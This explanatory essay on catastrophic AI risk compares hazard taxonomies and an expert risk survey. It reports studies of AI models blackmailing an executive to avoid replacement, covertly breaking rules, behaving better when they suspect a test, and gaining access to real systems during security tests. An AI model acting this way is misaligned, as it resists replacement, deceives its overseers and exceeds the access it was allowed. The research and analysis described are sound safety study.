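In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a sudden jump in hacking ability. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated computer network with stronger security than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, that meant 12 out of 12, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test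 in five hours*.

A jump in results need not mean an equally large jump in skill. Suppose that an attack takes 30 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and that one failure ends it. The number is invented, but the pattern is general:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A developer who measured only completed attacks would see a dangerous ability appear almost suddenly, even if the AI had been improving steadily at the individual steps. Measuring those steps can therefore make some emergent abilities predictable, as long as somebody has thought of the attack.

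AISI was looking for this ability and had been building harder networks since April, when another model completed the earlier test. This makes the result less alarming as an example of emergence, because the greater danger comes from abilities that nobody tests for. AISI also ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them.

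New goals could emerge too. An AI agent may break a long task into smaller goals and then pursue one of them at the expense of the task, much as a department can come to serve its own interests instead of the company's. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) describe a different kind of unexpected change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The trained model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers called for AI to enslave humans.

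The misalignment did not appear in a comparison run where the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The misaligned model therefore seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions, not just about code. It gave hostile answers to some questions, but most of its answers were still normal, and the experiment did not show it forming a goal and pursuing it over time.

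### Deception and power-seeking

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that an AI could be deceptive without being malicious, because deceiving a supervisor may be an easier way to gain approval than doing good work. They compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. A deceptive AI could likewise behave well until its overseers had cleared it or could no longer stop it, then take a "treacherous turn" and bypass human control.

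Schoen and colleagues (2025), of OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested models for such behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, across 26 evaluations. The rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after the researchers trained it to reason about a set of rules against deception.

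Part of this improvement, like Volkswagen's, may appear only during tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. The rate may therefore be higher in ordinary use. The covert actions took place in artificial situations, and none was a long-term plan to escape control. But a model waiting for a better opportunity would also do well on these tests.

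Power-seeking is a hazard because power is useful for almost any goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021), which gives a mathematical version of this idea. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the second door is the better choice three times out of four. Most agents would therefore keep their options open, and would tend to avoid being shut down because that leaves them very few options.

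According to the guide, this work shows that agents have incentives to acquire and maintain power. That claim is too strong for real systems. The theorem is about ideal agents and the share of possible goals that would lead them to seek power, but training does not produce ideal agents, and developers do not pick a model's goals at random.

Experiments give more direct evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, placed 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, company emails available to the model showed that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

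The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such case in real use. In another version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it judged the situation to be real, but in only about 7% of those in which it judged it to be a test. This is evidence against the view that the blackmail was mere role-play. Still, one threatening email falls far short of a catastrophe, which would require a system to acquire resources and influence that people could not take back.

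### Inherent and systemic hazards, and three levels of scope

Hendrycks and Mazeika call a hazard inherent if it is characteristic of the system itself, such as toxic materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the people and organisations around the system, for example bad management or a weak safety culture. On these definitions, proxy misspecification, emergent functionality, deception and power-seeking are mainly inherent. Enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in are mainly systemic, because they could result from AI that works as its makers intended. Weaponization involves both kinds, because the destructive capability is inherent and the pressures that lead people to use it are systemic.

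Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue against looking for a single root cause. For example, a monitoring tool might give so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. Competition might then lead the company to cut its safety team, so that nobody notices when a model falsifies a test result. It would be correct to trace the failure back to the model, but a better alarm or a larger team could also have prevented it. They conclude that research can improve safety even if it does not fix any particular failure, for instance by making safety features cheaper.

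The problem with this view is that almost any project can claim some indirect benefit. As a partial check, the guide recommends measuring whether a method improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. If a model scores better on a safety test only because it has become more capable overall, it may also have become more dangerous, so the net effect is unclear. This check can expose projects that mainly advance capabilities, but it works less well for changes in management or culture, which benchmarks can't measure.

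The guide also divides risks by scope, following earlier work that includes a 2001 US defence review. AI system risks concern whether an individual system can operate safely, and include unusual inputs and emergent functionality. Operational risks concern whether an organisation can run the system safely, and include theft of the model and staff who have stopped responding to alarms. Institutional and societal risks concern whether governments and other institutions act prudently, and include arms races.

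Security tests in the summer of 2026 show why it is useful to separate the levels. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gained access to real systems during these tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The system-level question is why a model went beyond the test, while the operational question is why the testers had not cut it off from real systems. Since this happened at four companies in one summer, carelessness at any one of them does not fully explain it, and the remedy may have to include common rules for testing.

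### Overlaps in the list

The same incident could come under at least four of the eight hazards, and the facts alone do not establish which description is right. It resembles weaponization because the models were carrying out attacks. It also resembles emergent functionality if the testers had not expected the models to get so far. It could be proxy misspecification if a model pursued breaking in as the objective, regardless of whose system it was. It would be power-seeking if a model sought the extra access for other purposes.

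These overlaps arise because the list combines different kinds of things:

| Hazard | Kind of item |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | A use that people make of AI |
| Enfeeblement | An end state of society |
| Eroded epistemics | An end state of society |
| Proxy misspecification | A cause, in how developers set a system's objective |
| Value lock-in | An end state of society |
| Emergent functionality | A way in which capabilities or goals arise |
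| Deception | A capability and behaviour of a system |
| Power-seeking | A behaviour of a system |

A single catastrophe could therefore involve most of the list. A company might give an AI a flawed objective, and the AI might seek power to pursue it, deceive its overseers about this, and permanently lock in the flawed objective. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, avoid some of this mixing by discussing deception and power-seeking as dangerous capabilities, and enfeeblement and value lock-in as systemic risks. They still expect most real risks to combine several categories.

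Overlap between hazards matters little to a researcher who wants ideas about what could go wrong. It matters more for the guide's expected-risk formula, which adds up the risks from all hazards. Suppose deception and power-seeking each have a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If they would always occur together, the total is 2%, but an analyst who added the two would get 4%. Because the eight hazards overlap, using them in the formula requires a correction.

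### Conjecture and present harms

Critics object that lists like this one rest on conjecture and draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this argument in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Present harms are well documented. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did so, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions.

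One of the objection's two claims, that the hazards are conjecture, has become weaker for some of them since 2022. AI-assisted attacks are happening, and researchers have measured deception and blackmail in the laboratory. The claim remains strong for value lock-in, and for the last part of every argument on the list, where a small harm grows into a catastrophe. For example, researchers can't infer how likely a model is to end civilisation from the finding that it cheats on 30% of some tasks.

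Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and critics are at least as concerned about research money and lawmakers' time, which, unlike worry, are limited.

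Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that rare but severe events are worth preparing for. Intelligence and defence agencies routinely plan for dangers that do not exist yet, and COVID-19 showed the harm that can come from neglecting an unlikely disaster. They accept that many people think an existential catastrophe from AI is improbable, but argue that even a low probability would justify some work.

COVID-19 only partly supports this. Pandemics had happened many times before, so experts could estimate how often to expect one, but no AI catastrophe has occurred. The argument from low probability and great harm also applies to any imaginable disaster, so it cannot show that these eight hazards deserve more attention than others.

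Their argument about timing is stronger. Engineers designed the early internet protocols without much thought for security, and users have had security problems ever since. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If the same is true of AI, most of those decisions will already have been made by the time a hazard causes large-scale harm. This is a reason to favour measures that are easy to add now and hard to add later, especially those that also reduce present harms. Better monitoring, for example, can detect both criminal misuse of a model today and a model that is hiding something from its developers.

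## Taxonomies that sort by cause, dimension or pathway

A taxonomy can avoid some of the overlap in the 2022 guide's list by sorting every risk by the same criterion. Four taxonomies from 2023 and 2025 cover much the same dangers but use different criteria, which affects the remedies an analyst is likely to think of.

An invented event makes these taxonomies easier to compare. An AI company that has fallen behind its competitors cuts its safety tests short and releases an AI agent that can find and exploit flaws in software. Criminals use the agent to break into a power company's control systems, shut down the grid and demand a ransom. The power company had left old software running, and its engineers had never practised restarting the grid by hand.

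### Sorting by cause

A year after the guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika published a simpler scheme for a general audience in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). It sorts risks by cause into four categories. Malicious use covers people who intentionally do harm with AI. The AI race covers competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or give up control to them. Organizational risks are accidents that result from complex systems and a poor safety culture, and rogue AIs are systems that people can't control.

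Hendrycks and colleagues want the categories to guide intervention, so they list measures for each one. They treat competition as a separate cause because it can lead sensible people to take terrible risks. For example, military leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if they thought the alternative was a 99% chance of losing a war. Both sides could reason this way, even though both would be safer if neither did.

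Organizational risks are a separate category because accidents also happen without much competition. The Chernobyl reactor was a state project, and the space race had largely faded by the time the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986. Ending the AI race would not end AI accidents. But the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, in India, appears in the AI race category, because the company had cut maintenance and training as its profits fell. An analyst can't classify an accident without knowing why the organization was careless, which may be the hardest thing to find out.

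The attack on the power grid is malicious use, since the criminals intended it. For that category, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to dangerous capabilities, screening customers, detecting misuse and making developers legally liable. Their closest real example, however, is in the chapter on the AI race, which describes how Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. An analyst who looked only under malicious use would miss that chapter's recommendations for safety regulation, which might have delayed the agent's release, and better cyberdefence, which might have protected the grid.

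### Sorting by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms by who is accountable for them, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. An analyst answers a list of yes-or-no questions in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
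| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Are they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the risk is Type 6, state weaponization. Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

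Type 1 is the most useful addition, because most earlier papers on large-scale risk dealt with a single misaligned system. Critch and Russell imagine companies automating their management one by one, since those that keep human managers can't compete. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other, until mines, factories and freight firms form a "production web" that can run without people. The web eventually uses up farmland and drinking water. Nobody intended this, and fixing any one company would not stop it. Critch and Russell conclude that some institution will have to monitor how automated systems interact worldwide.

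The type of the grid attack depends on who counts as the agent's creator. If it is the AI company, the attack is Type 4 if the company knew the danger and released the agent anyway, and Type 3 if it did not. But Critch and Russell also discuss repurposed tools under Type 5, such as delivery-drone software that someone adapts for carrying explosives. If the agent is treated as such a tool, the criminals' intentions determine the type.

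The distinction between Type 4 and Type 5 matters because their remedies differ. For Type 4, Critch and Russell recommend audits and industry standards that a company cannot ignore. For Type 5, they suggest program obfuscation, which scrambles software so that criminals can run it but can't remove the part that refuses dangerous requests. They admitted that the rigorous methods were still too inefficient to be practical. Obfuscation also wouldn't help if the company had released the agent without an effective safeguard.

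The questions in both classifications are all about the people who made the AI, so a power company could answer all five and still not know what to repair. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that TASRA also leaves out how many people take part in causing a catastrophe. The number matters for prevention because, in a plot that needs hundreds of people, any of them could refuse or warn someone.

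### Misuse, misalignment and systemic risk

Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility. Misuse risks come from people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment risks come from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Systemic risks arise from the way AI becomes part of society, without any one person or system being at fault. They intend the division to help readers see where to intervene, and present it as one of many possible schemes.

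They treat competition, accidents and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Hendrycks and colleagues give competition and accidents their own categories, and Critch and Russell give indifference one. Under the amplifier approach, the grid attack is classified as misuse amplified by competition. The hasty release is still recorded, but as a background condition, so an analyst would probably think first of stopping the criminals. The classification also changes easily with the details. If the agent had shut down hospitals that the criminals had told it to spare, the case would also involve misalignment, and if the failure had spread through connected networks, the risk would be partly systemic.

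Grey and Segerie also sort risks by severity. Local risks include events such as a regional power cut. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but civilisation can still recover. One of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's infrastructure. Only India and China have more than 800 million people, so an attack on any other country would fall short of the threshold unless the damage spread abroad.

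Within systemic risks, Grey and Segerie separate decisive from accumulative ones, a distinction the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had drawn for existential risk from AI. A decisive risk leads to catastrophe through one abrupt event, while an accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until an event it could once have survived becomes a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie's accumulative risks include mass unemployment, concentration of power, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in. The "boring apocalypses" of Liu and colleagues also fit this description.

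Repeated attacks on a grid could be an accumulative risk. Suppose a country has ten spare transformers, each attack destroys three of those in use, and factories deliver one new spare between attacks. After four attacks and the next delivery, two spares remain. The fifth attack is no larger than the others, but engineers can't fully repair the damage. An analyst who rated each attack separately would call all five minor. The analyst would have to track the number of spares, which is part of the country's coping capacity, to see the danger.

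### Dimensions and pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk on seven dimensions instead of putting it in one category. Chin compares this to psychiatric diagnosis, where a single label can miss much of a patient's condition. The paper covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

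| Dimension | What it describes | Chin's label for cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to cause harm | Intentional |
| Competency | Whether harm comes from the AI's abilities or its failures | Competent |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | Single-agent |
| Linearity | Whether causes form a simple chain or include feedback and cascades | Linear |
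| Reach | Whether harm stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalized |
| Order | Whether harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | First-order |

Chin labels the risks but does not estimate their probability or severity. The labels are meant to help people choose measures that work for many risks at once. For instance, checks on customers' identities suit intentional risks, and methods that examine a whole system suit non-linear risks.

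The dimensions can also help analysts find new risks. Chin suggests exploring their 192 combinations, which come from three values for entity and two for each of the other six dimensions. For example, changing cyber offence from intentional to unintentional and from one agent to several might lead an analyst to imagine two companies' automated defences mistaking each other for attackers, a case that none of the paper's six risks describes.

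Some of the labels do not fit the grid attack. Households that lose power had no part in the attack, so the harm is not internalized. One failure can overload other parts of a grid, so the process may not be linear either. Mislabeling it as linear would affect how the risk is managed, because Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and other methods for non-linear ones. The labels are also hard to apply consistently. Chin calls the competency dimension of gradual loss of control "variable" when discussing that risk but "competent" in the summary table.

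The second half of Chin's method, the pathway model, is more useful here. It traces a risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences, and shows where people could intervene. For cyber offence, the hazard is an AI model that can attack computer systems, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. Developers can reduce the hazard by limiting the AI model's abilities, and potential victims can strengthen their defences and prepare to limit the damage.

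The grid attack would have a longer pathway:

Competition → shortened tests → release → criminals obtain the agent → break-in → shutdown → long power cut

This connects the taxonomy to the risk equation. More thorough tests could reduce the hazard by revealing dangerous abilities before release. Disconnecting the control systems from the internet would reduce exposure, updating the old software would reduce vulnerability, and practising a manual restart would improve coping capacity. The other three taxonomies made it easy to overlook the power company's choices, but this one shows them as clearly as the AI company's.

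Pathways also help show whether acting on the hazard is practical. Chin notes that a model able to attack computer systems can also help defend them, so removing the ability would remove that help too. In gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many kinds of work, which most people want, so much of the response has to come downstream. For a superintelligent AI, Chin puts the main measures upstream.

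An analyst can still leave out important causes by starting the pathway too late. Chin's pathway for cyber offence begins with the development of a capable model, and the race to build AI is listed separately, under geopolitical risk. Someone who copied that starting point would miss the pressure that led to the hasty release. A pathway also describes only one scenario, as Chin acknowledges. If the power company blocked this attack, the criminals might bribe an employee instead.

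### Why the categories overlap

Risk managers usually want categories to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every relevant risk belongs in exactly one, according to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other industries. Exclusive categories prevent double counting and make it clear which team should deal with a risk, while exhaustive ones are supposed to keep risks from being missed.

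A taxonomy can be exhaustive without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would classify every harm but teach nothing about them. Their own taxonomy is exhaustive because each question it asks has only two answers, a method they borrowed from the fault trees that safety engineers use. But even an exhaustive taxonomy doesn't identify every specific catastrophe. The category "worse than expected" would cover thousands of accidents that nobody has imagined, but it would not help anyone prevent a particular one.

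Exclusive categories are harder to achieve, because most disasters depend on several causes. The grid attack required a capable agent, criminals and a poorly protected power company. If ten attacks all depended on both a hasty release and criminal intent, preventing the hasty releases or stopping the criminals would each prevent all ten, so the shares of attacks preventable by each measure would add up to 200%. An analyst can avoid this by assigning each attack to its primary cause, but none of the four taxonomies gives a rule for choosing one when every cause was necessary.

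Sorting by the earliest cause also fails when causes form a loop. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that mistakes progress in capabilities for progress in safety. Its work speeds up AI development. This intensifies competition, which leaves less time to check whether the next project improves safety. Competition and organisational failure each make the other worse, so neither is the earliest cause.

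People can reasonably classify the same event in different ways. One example is the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs interacted in a way that wiped almost a trillion dollars off US share prices within minutes, though prices soon recovered. Critch and Russell use it as an example of diffused responsibility. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to warn about military competition, because automated weapons could escalate a mistake into war just as quickly. Chin uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, since the programs had taken years to spread through the market.

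Grey and Segerie report that many of the more than 1,600 risks collected in *The AI risk repository* (2024) do not fit cleanly into any single category.

### How authors' interests shape the categories

Several classifications of the same event can be correct, so researchers choose between them partly according to what they want to study or change. Chin says the paper includes weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because leading AI companies already test their models for related abilities. Its categories therefore partly reflect what those companies chose to measure.

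Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. They developed categories for the risks and remedies in each field, and one of the two researchers then classified the papers by title and abstract. Ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers were mostly about anticipating dangers from AI's capabilities. Transparency, reproducibility and weak governance were concerns in both fields.

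Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to judge how far each paper engaged with the other field. It classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and 59 as attempts to bridge the two fields. Many of the disengaged papers may have been about something else, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. The way papers were selected may also partly explain the contrast in subjects, since the ethics papers came from conferences and many of the safety papers came from chosen laboratories and researchers.

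The study compared research papers, not published taxonomies, so its relevance to taxonomies is an inference. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026), a survey focused on regulation, supports that inference. It includes a table of four other taxonomies, all of which have a category for discrimination or fairness. By contrast, none of the four taxonomies that focus on large-scale or catastrophic risk has such a category among its main categories, although some discuss unfair treatment elsewhere.

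In the grid attack, a safety researcher might ask what the agent could do and why the company released it, while an ethics researcher might ask which neighbourhoods lost power longest and whether anyone compensated the residents. The ethics researcher's questions also matter for catastrophic risk, because people who depend on electric medical equipment or can't afford a generator are more vulnerable to the same power cut. A taxonomy that covers only the causes of an attack leaves out these differences in vulnerability.

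### Using more than one taxonomy

Koessler and Schuett advise companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence not to rely on a single taxonomy, because any one will probably miss important risks. They recommend at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks, several more for each source of risk, and regular reviews, for example every three or six months. This takes a lot of work. A single Google DeepMind taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors.

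Combining two ways of sorting risks can reveal gaps in research. Koessler and Schuett describe how Google DeepMind researchers made a table that crossed the technical sources of misalignment with the paths by which misalignment could lead to an existential catastrophe. When they placed existing research in the table, some cells stayed empty. An empty cell may be a neglected danger or an impossible combination, and researchers can investigate which it is.

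The taxonomies should be complementary, because some overlap. Those of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Grey and Segerie would both put the grid attack under deliberate misuse. Combining either one with a pathway model would add more, because the company would also have to consider who runs the grid, how an attacker could reach it and how long repairs would take. An AI company may know little about these, so it would need to involve power companies before it releases the agent.

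## Expert and national measurements of vulnerability

A pathway model shows that an attack on a power grid depends partly on the power company's weaknesses, but doesn't measure them. Researchers have tried to measure vulnerability to AI risks across whole societies by asking experts to rate it and by collecting national statistics.

### The survey and its list of risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in AI risk from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

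The 24 risks the experts rated came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. According to *The AI risk repository*, the researchers extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. They started with an existing taxonomy of risks from language models and revised its categories until every relevant risk fit. Their additions included security flaws in AI systems, competition between developers, and AI that fails or pursues its own goals.

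The resulting classification has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average framework in the collection covered eight of the 24. The full list is therefore very broad and includes offensive content and the energy use of data centres as well as biological weapons.

The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so Saeri and colleagues set out to assess both. They describe the repository's taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to the repository's own documentation, the domains overlap and coders put each risk in the most relevant one. For example, "dangerous capabilities" includes an AI's skill at cyberattacks and weapons design, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use such skills. The risk of an AI helping someone make a biological weapon would belong in both.

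### The severity ratings

Experts rated only risks in their own areas of expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
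| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

The severity score is the average level, weighted by the points. Suppose an expert gives 5 points to negligible harm, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic:

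0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

An expert who split the points equally between substantial and severe harm would also arrive at 3.5, but would be giving catastrophe no chance at all. Saeri and colleagues therefore report the probability of catastrophe separately. These are the five risks with the highest severity scores:

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
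|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | about 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | about 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | about 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | about 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Under "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The scores of the top five are too close for their order to mean much. The intervals show only how much an average might change with a different sample of experts, not how wrong the experts might be.

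In the other scenario, where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the chance of catastrophe fell for the most severe risks but stayed at 5% or more for all 24. Besides the three in the table, the only other risks that remained above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. Only 34 of the experts listed environmental harm as an area of expertise.

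Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, so one expert might have imagined strict licensing of AI models and another better staff training. A government therefore can't use the fall from 21.5% to 12% to decide which measures to adopt, or to determine whether they would reduce the hazard, exposure or vulnerability. Some of the largest falls may also have occurred because those risks started higher.

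The ranking changed when all the experts, whatever their specialism, chose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI, which ranked 20th by severity, came eighth.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

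The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. So did "affected stakeholders", people whom AI affects even if they don't use it, such as someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system. Developers mostly received 3 or 4. Companies that supply computing power and data received 2 for most risks.

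The ratings for responsibility were largely the reverse of those for vulnerability. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so for most risks. Affected stakeholders mostly scored 2 or 3.

Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, because those who could prevent the harm would not bear most of it. A company that delays a model to make it safer loses business to competitors, while everyone benefits from its caution. In aviation, too, passengers are vulnerable to crashes but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Mandatory standards and legal liability give airlines and manufacturers strong reasons to protect passengers, but Saeri and colleagues argue that comparable rules for AI are new or missing. The mismatch is therefore a reason to examine the rules, but does not by itself show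 that something has gone wrong.

The definitions also partly explain why the experts rated affected stakeholders as vulnerable. Affected stakeholders are by definition people whom AI affects, so the experts were unlikely to call them invulnerable. Responsibility combined an obligation to act, the ability to act, and a causal role in the harm, which can point to different actors. One expert rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try. Another might agree with that expert about what regulators should do but still give them a 5 because they have the power to set rules.

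The experts agreed most at the extremes of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because consensus required more than 60% of experts to choose the median, and a median of 5 means that at least half of them chose 5.

The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy. Health care received a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Agriculture and manufacturing, the arts, and accommodation and food services generally received 2 or 3.

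These sectors are too broad to guide many decisions. Power companies are grouped with shops and warehouses, so that sector's rating is of little use for judging how vulnerable the grid is. "Accommodation, food and other services" also includes civic organisations. One expert objected to this sector's low rating for cyberattacks, citing a 2022 attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that compromised the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

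### Exposure as part of vulnerability

Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity, whereas the risk equation has separate terms for exposure and vulnerability. Their "sensitivity", which is how much harm an actor would suffer if the hazard occurred, is close to "vulnerability" in the equation.

A single rating that combines exposure and vulnerability does not show a manager which of the two to reduce to lower risk the most. Suppose one hospital uses AI in every department but has well-practised backup procedures, while another uses it only in its pharmacy and has no backup. Both might receive a 3, although the first could reduce its risk most by using AI in fewer places, and the second by preparing for a failure.

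Saeri and colleagues also gave exposure an unusual definition, as the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. This works for overreliance on AI but works badly for cyberattacks, because criminals can use AI against a hospital that has none. An expert who applied the definition literally would give such a hospital too low a rating.

The experts did not all rate vulnerability on the same basis. One argued that attacks on AI systems would harm users, but only developers and deployers (organisations that put AI into products or services) were exposed to them. The median rating for users was still "highly vulnerable".

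Multiplying the vulnerability ratings by the probabilities of catastrophe would also be a mistake, because it would count exposure and vulnerability twice. When experts estimated those probabilities, they were already judging a world with its present exposure and vulnerability.

### How far to trust the probabilities

The percentages are averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk may be worse calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasting. People who worry about a risk are also more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. The researchers could track 826 invitations, and 163 of the recipients (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form.

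An average can also hide deep disagreement. If three-quarters of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the rest put it at 78%, the average is 21%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

A more serious problem is that "catastrophic" covers very different harms. A risk reaches level 5 if it causes either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which equates one death with $100,000. One expert noted that the scale would count it as a catastrophe if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another considered AI-assisted scams catastrophic at $20 billion a year, apparently because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. The survey did not separate the two criteria, so its figure of 18 risks out of 24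 can't show how likely AI is to kill a million people.

The financial scale also has a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin at $100 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose. The researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year.

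The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

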